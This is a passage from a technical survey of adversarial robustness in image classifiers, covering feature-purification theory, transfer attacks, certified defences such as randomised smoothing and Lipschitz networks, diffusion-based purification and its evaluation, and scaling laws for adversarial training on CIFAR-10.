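Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, explain the flaw in ordinary training differently. In their view, most of each learned feature is already robust, but training mixes in a small contribution from many other features, which they call a dense mixture, and adversarial training mainly removes it.

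They assume that each image combines a few items from a large dictionary of features, plus some noise. Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 independent features and an image contains 49 of them, each with a strength of +1/7 or −1/7. The image then has an l_2 length of 1. Let the label be the sign of the sum of the strengths. Leaving out the noise, an attack works as follows:

1. The sum of the 49 strengths is typically about 1 in size and never less than 1/7, or 0.143.
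2. The attacker shifts the strength of all 10,000 features by 0.001 against the label. This perturbation has an l_2 size of √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, a tenth of the image's length.
3. A linear classifier that adds up all the features sees its score move by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which reverses almost every answer.
4. A network that ignores any feature weaker than 0.05 registers a change only in the 49 features that are present. Its score moves by 0.049, too little to change the answer.

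A neural network can ignore weak signals because a common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Ordinary training doesn't make full use of this ability. Each gradient descent step adds to a neuron's weights a little of whatever direction correlates with the label on average, and over many steps each neuron accumulates a small amount of almost every feature. These small amounts have little effect on a clean image because it contains so few of the features, but an attacker can perturb all of them at once.

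For two-layer networks on this kind of data, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training gives nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited examples. Adversarial training with a simple gradient attack gives nearly perfect accuracy against every perturbation of the same size. They also proved that linear classifiers and several other simple models cannot become robust on this data, which supports Mądry's observation that robustness requires a larger network.

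Allen-Zhu and Li disagree with Tsipras's model about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. In their dictionary model, one network can be both accurate and robust, but ordinary training tends to find a different one, so the fault lies in the training process as well as the data. Their proof covers only small networks and tidy artificial data, but experiments on CIFAR-10 gave some support. When they continued training ordinary networks adversarially, most neurons' weights stayed close to their previous direction, with a similarity of around 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. For one network, ResNet-34, robust accuracy still rose from zero to over 42%, while clean accuracy fell from above 80% to somewhere above 65%. That drop does not follow from the theory, in which robustness barely reduces accuracy.

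### Whether adversarial training removes the cause

Adversarial training changes how much a network relies on the patterns in the data, but not the patterns themselves. In Tsipras's model, the network stops using the weak features altogether. A second model, by Ilyas and colleagues, suggests that the network may only rely on them less.

In this model, each class forms a normal distribution, and the best ordinary classifier gives each direction a weight equal to the class mean divided by the variance. Consider two directions with the same mean but variances of 0.01 and 1. The first gets 100 times the weight of the second, so a small perturbation along it has a large effect. Under l_2 adversarial training, the classifier behaves as if each variance σ² were

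½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with ε while ε is small. At 1/λ = 0.1, the two variances become 0.137 and 1.19, and the first direction gets only 8.7 times the weight of the second. The classifier still uses the fragile direction, but much less. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, a preference for features that fit the attacker's norm.

For small perturbations in the chosen norm, it may hardly matter whether a network drops a feature or only turns it down. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models do drop non-robust features, which bears on how networks store them. But in every version of the theory, which features count as fragile depends on the norm. Training against l_∞ changes does not push the network to drop a feature that withstands them but fails under l_1 changes or rotations.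 This fits the poor transfer between norms. It also means that even if adversarial training deals with non-robust features perfectly, it removes only one source of fragility, as the training norm defines it, and so fails the first condition for reaching a cause.

Adversarial training has another benefit, which would be hard to explain if it only patched a weakness. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks follow edges and other visible parts of an image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. When they attacked robust networks with much larger perturbations than those used in training, the altered images often looked like the wrong class. Robust networks have therefore learned features closer to the ones people use, at least for the images in these tests.

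### Attacks that transfer from robust networks

If different robust networks rely on the same, more visible features, an attack that changes those features should transfer well between them. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on ImageNet in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. For the main transfer test, they used 2,000 images to build attacks on four small networks of each kind, then applied those attacks to eight larger networks of each kind. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

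| Attack built on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust networks produced stronger attacks than ordinary networks did, by 35 percentage points against other robust networks and 6 against ordinary ones. Since each column uses the same targets and images, differences in the targets' clean accuracy cannot explain these gaps. The pattern also held for attacks between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which have quite different architectures.

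The limit in this test was 16/255 in l_∞, four times the usual value for ImageNet. A perturbation of that size can alter features that would count as robust at 4/255, so the result does not show that robust networks are weaker within the range they are normally trained for. It does complicate the claim that transfer comes from non-robust features, because attacks can also transfer through shared robust features once the perturbation is large enough to change them.

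There is also a practical risk that an attacker who cannot inspect a company's network could download a public robust one and use it to build attacks against the company's. Awad and colleagues argue that evaluations should therefore measure both how well a model resists attacks and how well attacks built on it work against other models.

### Non-robust features and private training data

Non-robust features can also be worth keeping. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a network tries to reconstruct its training images, such as the faces of the people it learned to recognise. Researchers have usually blamed such leaks on networks retaining too much information about individual training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that whether people can see the features a network learns matters more.

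Two of their experiments separate memorisation from leakage. Reconstruction failed when they shuffled the labels so that a network could only memorise its training set. When they deleted about 97% of the pixels in each training image, an attacker could still produce a face that a separate network matched to the right person 59% of the time. The rate was 63% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

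They then compared 18 networks, with and without defences meant to reduce stored information. The networks that leaked less were also easier to fool, and a regression based mainly on robust accuracy explained about 93% of the variation in leakage. All the networks had zero robust accuracy at 8/255, so the comparison used much smaller perturbations, of at most 0.64/255. The comparison covers only fragile networks and does not measure how much more a PGD-trained network would leak.

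To test cause and effect, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. Their method perturbs an image of one person until the network identifies it as another, then trains the network to give that second answer. It combines this with ordinary training:

minimise the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y′) ],

where y′ is a randomly chosen wrong label and λ sets the weight of the second term. Mądry's method would train the network to keep the answer y for the perturbed image. The reversed method rewards it for following the perturbation, and so for using non-robust features.

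They trained ten networks on photographs of celebrities, adding the extra term to a randomly chosen half. With the term, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, as expected. This is useful evidence for the features theory, because the experiment changes the supposed cause in the opposite direction from adversarial training, and fragility changes with it. The results cover high-resolution image classifiers, mostly for faces. Some other privacy defences, which disrupt the attacker's gradients, do not show the same trade-off.

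## From 2019: Mathematical guarantees and cleaning the input

Adversarial training protects a network against the changes used in training, so the developer has to choose those changes in advance. Two other defences avoid this choice. One proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. The other uses a generative model to clean each image before an ordinary network classifies it.

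### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a stated distance of an input. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on true robustness, so no future attack can reduce it.

The first certification methods analysed the network itself. Exact methods either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that none of these had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods are faster but may fail to certify a robust image, and they had not worked on ImageNet either.

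### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certified a different classifier, which they built on top of the network. Earlier researchers had already used this technique, randomised smoothing, but with weaker guarantees. Given an image, the smoothed classifier adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks the network to label the noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Suppose the top class would get a share p_A of the votes over all possible noise, and the runner-up a share p_B. No perturbation with an l_2 size below

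R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, a top share of 90% and a runner-up share of 5%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. If all the remaining votes go to the runner-up, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the radius is 0.64. It would be 0.13 for a top share of 60% and 1.16 for 99%.

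The proof for two classes looks for the network that would suffer most from the attack:

1. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Many different networks could give the top class a share p_A of the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.
3. For that network, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where ‖δ‖₂ is the l_2 size of δ.
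4. The top class still wins if this share is above one half, which holds whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With p_A = 90% and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.5 cannot lower p_A below 61%. The argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks of any size or design.

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
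2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower limit on its true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit is about 89.7%, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.63. Even if all of them agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because a finite sample can't prove that the share is exactly 100%.

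The network has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same kind of noise. The table shows their ImageNet results with the best noise level for each radius.

| l_2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but with that few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of images at σ = 0.25. An attacker can also cause abstentions by using a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius to make the vote nearly a tie.

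### What the radius covers

Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest l_2 radius anyone can certify from the vote shares alone. Certificates for other norms therefore have to fit inside the l_2 ball. Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces a perturbation with an l_2 size of ε√d, so covering the usual l_∞ limit requires an l_2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 (8/255) and about 6.1 on ImageNet (4/255). According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this kind of conversion has nevertheless produced leading certified results in l_∞.

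Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so the smoothed networks in the table would certify at most 12% of ImageNet images at an l_2 radius of 6.1. The two adversarially trained ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues compared were about 45% and 46% accurate under l_∞ attacks of up to 4/255. Much of this gap comes from the conversion, because the l_2 ball of radius 6.1 also contains many perturbations that the l_∞ limit forbids.

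Higher resolution weakens smoothing less than the factor √d suggests. A large image stays recognisable under more noise than a small one, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and the noise on them partly averages out. Developers can therefore use a larger σ and certify a larger l_2 radius.

A certificate proves that no change to the input inside the ball can alter the network's answer, so no later attack can do so either. It doesn't cover rotations, shifts or other changes outside the ball. Keeping the same answer is also a mistake if a change inside the ball turns a 3 into a 5, as happened with the certified MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

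### Networks with limited sensitivity

Smoothing works because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote shares can change. A developer can instead build a similar limit into the network by keeping its Lipschitz constant in l_2 at or below a known value K. A perturbation of size r then moves the list of output scores by at most K · r.

The certificate follows from the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If the whole list of scores moves by a distance s, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most √2 · s, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The answer is therefore safe against any perturbation smaller than

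R = margin / (√2 · K).

If "cat" scores 2.1, "dog" scores 1.4 and K = 1, the radius is 0.7/1.41 ≈ 0.49. This certificate has no chance of error and, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, takes only one pass through the network, compared with about 100,000 for smoothing.

It is hard to find a K that is both valid and small. Standard networks without attention layers have a Lipschitz constant, but computing the smallest one exactly is NP-hard even for two layers. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal distances tenfold and shrinks vertical ones tenfold, and the next does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100. But the two layers cancel out, so the true constant is 1. Using the bound therefore makes the certified radius a hundred times smaller than it could be.

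Designers avoid this waste by using orthogonal matrices as weights. These rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each has a constant of exactly 1, and so does their product. But an ordinary training step makes the matrices slightly non-orthogonal, and correcting them takes a lot of computation. Most certified networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping.

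Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced this computation by updating each orthogonal matrix with a small rotation. Because the rotations are small, a short formula approximates them well, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the training data, they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

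They also had to replace convolutions, the usual way for a network to combine neighbouring pixels. Averaging two neighbours erases a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, so it doesn't preserve distances. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and does the mixing with the orthogonal matrices.

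The result, LipNeXt, has one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and keeps improving with size. At an l_2 radius of 1, its certified accuracy there is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues also report the best clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The improvement with size fits the law of robustness, which links smooth fitting to large models, although the law does not predict certified accuracy.

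### The price of a guarantee

A small change to an image can flip a classifier's answer only if its scores change quickly, so limiting sensitivity addresses a mechanism behind adversarial examples. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested this without training on adversarial examples. They added random noise to training images and penalised the network whenever its internal features moved too far. A final stage assigned each image to the class of the nearest stored prototype. On MNIST, this classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20 in l_∞, while classifiers without the penalty lost nearly all of theirs. The penalty is applied only at sampled points, so it does not certify robustness. The tests were also limited to three attacks, all of which relied on gradients.

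A small K is not enough on its own. As Khan and colleagues note, the least sensitive classifier possible gives every image the same scores, which makes it useless. The classifier also needs large margins, and earlier Lipschitz networks struggled to fit even CIFAR-100. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) conclude in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that certified defences often run slowly or withstand attacks less well than adversarially trained networks. The difference is especially large when developers train adversarially on additional generated images.

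Certificates can use distances other than pixel norms. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein that certifies robustness in LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's representations of two images and is meant to approximate human judgement. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. In the same test, an adversarially trained network kept only 9.8% accuracy under attack. A classifier with a guarantee can therefore beat adversarial training when the test uses a distance suited to the guarantee. However, the guarantee is meaningful only to the extent that the distance is, and LPIPS may not always match human judgement.

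### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation from the input before classification. Early versions, including PixelDefend, failed against adaptive attacks. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) revived the idea with DiffPure, a method that uses diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

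1. Take an image x, which may contain a perturbation.
2. Add noise: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is random normal noise and α is between 0 and 1.
3. Run the diffusion model from this noise level back to zero, which also adds a little new noise at each step.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For their main CIFAR-10 tests against l_∞ attacks, Nie and colleagues used a tenth of the full noising process, which makes α about 0.9. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation. They proved that adding more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. But too much noise removes whatever identifies the object, so the choice of α has to balance removing the attack against preserving the object.

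On CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best network of the same architecture that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, DiffPure's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 41% to 44%, depending on the classifier. DiffPure also seemed to protect against several kinds of change at once, as the table shows for another CIFAR-10 classifier. The StAdv attack slightly bends the image.

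| Defence | l_∞ (8/255) | l_2 (1) | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in l_∞ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training in l_2 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

If these figures had held, purification would have met the first condition for reaching a cause, since nobody had trained the diffusion model or the classifier on attacks. One of Nie and colleagues' tests already gave a reason to doubt the figures. When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

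### Stronger attacks on purification

An attacker needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and storing every step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs little memory but is sensitive to numerical errors. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, so they could compute its gradient directly. They averaged the gradient over 20 random runs. Under PGD, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) also found earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and measured a similar accuracy of 45.8%.

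At the usual l_2 limit of 0.5, however, DiffPure had 79.5% accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests. This was close to the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks of 2022, so the l_∞ result does not hold for every norm.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further gradient errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, rounding made the gradient calculation run the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels from those used in purification. They also objected to judging an attack on a single purification. Suppose a perturbed image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications. A single test will usually miss the failure, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already made this point about resubmission in *DiffHammer*.

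| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: one purification, adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim: one purification, shorter denoising process | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues: majority vote over ten purifications, exact gradients | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues: all ten purifications must succeed, exact gradients | 17.2% |

Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than Nie and colleagues did for the 70.6% result, so a weaker classifier does not explain the drop. They also tested MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its developers had missed the gradient through that guide. Accuracy fell from a reported 92.7% to 25.8% by majority vote, and to 2.7% when every purification had to succeed.

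The original figures remain in use. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) compared their defence with a 71.3% result for DiffPure.

### Where the protection comes from

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, which contradicts the natural explanation for its success. On CIFAR-10, the average l_2 distance from the originals rose from 1.1 before purification to 3.6 afterwards. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purification mostly smooths or redirects perturbations and rarely restores the original. This also explains why one of the 2018 attacks works badly here. The attack treats the cleaning step as if it did nothing, which is a good approximation for image compression but not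 for a diffusion model that noticeably alters even clean images.

To measure the role of randomness, Liu and Wei gave the attacker the same random numbers that the purifier would use.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | ImageNet (4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown noise, one run per gradient | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Unknown noise, gradient averaged over many runs | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Known noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |

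*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had reached the same conclusion with a similar test. For a purifier that adds noise both before and during denoising, most of the protection disappeared only when the attacker knew all of the noise. Averaging can't fully replace this knowledge, because the best perturbation differs from one run to the next. Liu and Wei found a similarity of only 0.17 between the directions of the averaged attack and the best attack on a particular run, where 1 would mean the same direction.

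A real attacker will not usually know the random numbers, so the last row is a stricter test than most defences undergo. Most of the apparent robustness was gradient masking of the kind Athalye and colleagues had found in random defences, but the remaining 23.7% on CIFAR-10 is still far better than an undefended network would achieve.

Liu and Wei traced this remaining protection to compression. With the noise fixed, the diffusion model shrank the distances between slightly different versions of an image to about a quarter of their original size. More noise compressed them further and raised accuracy under the known-noise attack, from 8.6% after 50 noising steps to 35.3% after 150. This compression resembles a Lipschitz limit in front of the classifier, but it provides no certificate. The one-quarter figure is an average over random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the changes that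 shrink least. According to Liu and Wei's analysis, changes that lead from one natural-looking image to another hardly shrink at all.

Purification leaves the classifier as fragile as before, and the purifier is another neural network that an attacker can manipulate. Kassis and colleagues proved that an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Liu and colleagues improved purification by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, but this requires choosing an attack in advance, which purification otherwise avoids.

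Combining purification with smoothing produces certificates, because a diffusion model can remove the noise that smoothing adds to each copy of an image before the network classifies that copy. These guarantees require thousands of copies per image and apply only to small l_2 changes. Taking a majority vote over only a few purified copies requires less compute but provides no guarantee.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack without a norm bound. It changes neighbouring pixels together, which makes the perturbation smooth, so noise does not easily hide it. The attack keeps the LPIPS distance to the original below 0.05. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.1% for both purifiers they tested, even with majority voting over as many as 128 purifications. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) presents a newer purifier that withstands this attack substantially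 better, while standard ones again scored 0.0%. That test used 64 images. It also averaged gradients over 20 runs, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10, so a stronger version of the attack may lower the newer purifier's accuracy.

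## From 2020: More data, larger models and a predicted ceiling

Certificates and purification did not replace adversarial training, but by 2020 its progress had slowed. The best CIFAR-10 networks had 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in l_∞, or 59.5% when trained with additional images from outside the dataset. Researchers then tried larger networks, more data and more computation, which had worked elsewhere in deep learning. Unless stated otherwise, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results below use a limit of 8/255 in l_∞.

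### What each ingredient contributes

For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks, mostly changing one factor at a time. Their baseline used Mądry's method with ten attack steps to train a 28-layer Wide ResNet (a common type of convolutional network) with 36 million parameters.

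Gowal and colleagues ran most experiments twice, once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from a large collection of tiny web pictures. The extra images had no CIFAR-10 labels, so the team used an ordinary classifier to guess them, a technique taken from Carmon and colleagues (2019). The table gives robust accuracy.

| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 alone | With extra images |
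|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| TRADES loss | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| Larger network (46 layers, twice the width) | 53.2% | 61.1% |
| SiLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU | 51.4% | 59.5% |
| Averaged weights, best setting | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| All four, with 70 layers and 267 million parameters | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The extra images contributed most, adding 7.6 points of robust accuracy to the baseline and raising clean accuracy from 84.9% to 90.9%. This fits the earlier theory that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. The images also had to resemble CIFAR-10. The team built its own sets from the images that a classifier matched most confidently to a CIFAR-10 class. Robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 of these images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. The last 500,000 were poorer matches and no longer helped.

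Larger networks came second, and depth helped more than width. A 46-layer network beat a wider 28-layer one by about a point, with or without extra images, and both took about five hours to train. Weight averaging adds almost no computation. After each update, the developer mixes a little of the new weights into a running average, which the finished network uses. SiLU's gain without extra images was only 0.6 points, and it is less certain because ten repeats of the baseline varied with a standard deviation of 0.23. Other smooth activation functions did not reliably help.

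Stronger attacks during training also raised robust accuracy, with diminishing returns. Without extra images, it was 33.5% with one attack step, 47.8% with two, 50.8% with ten and 51.3% with sixteen.

Some apparent gains came from gradient masking. One network trained with MART, an alternative to TRADES, scored 71.1% against 20-step PGD but 60.6% against a stronger set of attacks.

The combined recipe also set records on CIFAR-100, reaching 30.0% robust accuracy without extra images and 36.9% with them. Gowal and colleagues attributed their results to an accumulation of small factors and thought further progress might need fundamentally new techniques.

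### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually keep training after they fit every training image without losing accuracy on new images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that when networks are trained adversarially, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling past a certain point while accuracy on attacked test images gets worse. This effect, called robust overfitting, appeared on four datasets, including ImageNet, and under both l_∞ and l_2 attacks. Clean accuracy can stay stable while it happens, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy can miss it.

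The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues tried several other standard remedies, including data augmentation, and none alone improved significantly on early stopping. They also suggested that Mądry's original method could match newer ones if training stopped in time. Gowal and colleagues stopped all their runs early and still found TRADES about a point ahead of Mądry's method.

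Early stopping does not remove the problem. When Gowal and colleagues doubled the length of training, robust accuracy fell from 50.8% to 50.2% without extra images and from 58.4% to 57.0% with them, even though they kept the best weights from each run. Weight averaging makes the choice of when to stop less critical, because the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 passes through the data.

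### Generated training images

If a network overfits because it sees the same images too often, new images should help. The supply of suitable photographs is limited, as the experiment with a million web pictures showed, but a generative model can produce as many images as a developer's computing power allows. Several groups, including Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), trained networks on generated images, and by 2023 the generated sets contained up to 50 million.

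The quality of the generator matters too. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model whose images were closer to real ones. Robust accuracy reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, 4.6 and 8.0 points above the previous records. Their networks used no outside photographs but also beat earlier networks that did. Huang and colleagues call this approach arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

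Generated images help even though the diffusion model was trained only on the original dataset, because its design and training build in assumptions about how images vary. Its samples fill the gaps between the 50,000 real images with plausible ones, so the classifier can no longer succeed by memorising a small set of images. In terms of sample complexity theory, the generator supplies some of the prior knowledge that the theorem assumes the learner lacks.

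### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because researchers had not scaled far enough. They adapted scaling laws, the formulas language model developers use to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Their version adds the quality of the generated images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match.

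They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. Seven generator settings produced images with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. Each network saw nearly every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones. For a network with N parameters trained on D images of FID F, their main fit is

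loss ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, although better images can. The formula also predicted the loss well for two generator settings that the team had left out of the fit. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

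accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss.

These fits showed that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, and that Wang's record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a point higher than Wang's.

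Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%.

### The predicted ceiling

Putting numbers into the two formulas shows how little further scaling would bring. The first row of the table roughly matches the 73.71% network.

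| Parameters and images | FID | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million and 500 million | 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 74% |
| Ten times as many of each | 1.65 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 90% |

The second row takes a hundred times the computation of the first and gains about four points. With the best generator in the study, even an infinitely large network and dataset would stop at about 84%. Reaching 90% would also require perfect images. (AutoAttack accuracy is typically about a point lower than these predictions.)

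Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That is about 700 million times the roughly 1.4 × 10^21 operations that the record network needed, and it would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Even then, the formula predicts only about 89%.

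The diminishing returns at currently feasible scales are well supported by hundreds of training runs, but the exact ceiling is less certain. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, so the floor for perfect images is an extrapolation. A different formula, which allows for overfitting to poor images, raises that floor from 0.48 to 0.52 and lowers the ceiling to about 87%. Both formulas describe Wide ResNets trained with one recipe on one small dataset, and a better architecture or training method could change the constants. Bartoldson and colleagues agree, and call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

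### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A floor on the loss could mean that either the training recipe or the test is flawed. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

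On the attacked images, the people were right about 64% of the time on average and GPT-4 44% of the time. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set of 10,000 images, the researchers assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. This gives an average of 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

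The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. In one of these, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to show any class clearly.

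If the invalid images are removed, 10,000 − 727 = 9,273 remain, and the network's score becomes

7,371/9,273 = 79.49%.

The corresponding estimate for people is 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points after the correction. Invalid images therefore explain only part of the network's failures.

The corrected score is probably slightly too high, because the team inspected only the images that the network got wrong. Some of the 7,371 images that it got right may also be invalid. If 200 were, removing them would lower the score to 79.0%. The study also had only three human participants, all colleagues who knew the dataset. The attacks targeted the network, so the 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. People also made mistakes on some unaltered images, so the perturbation did not cause every human error.

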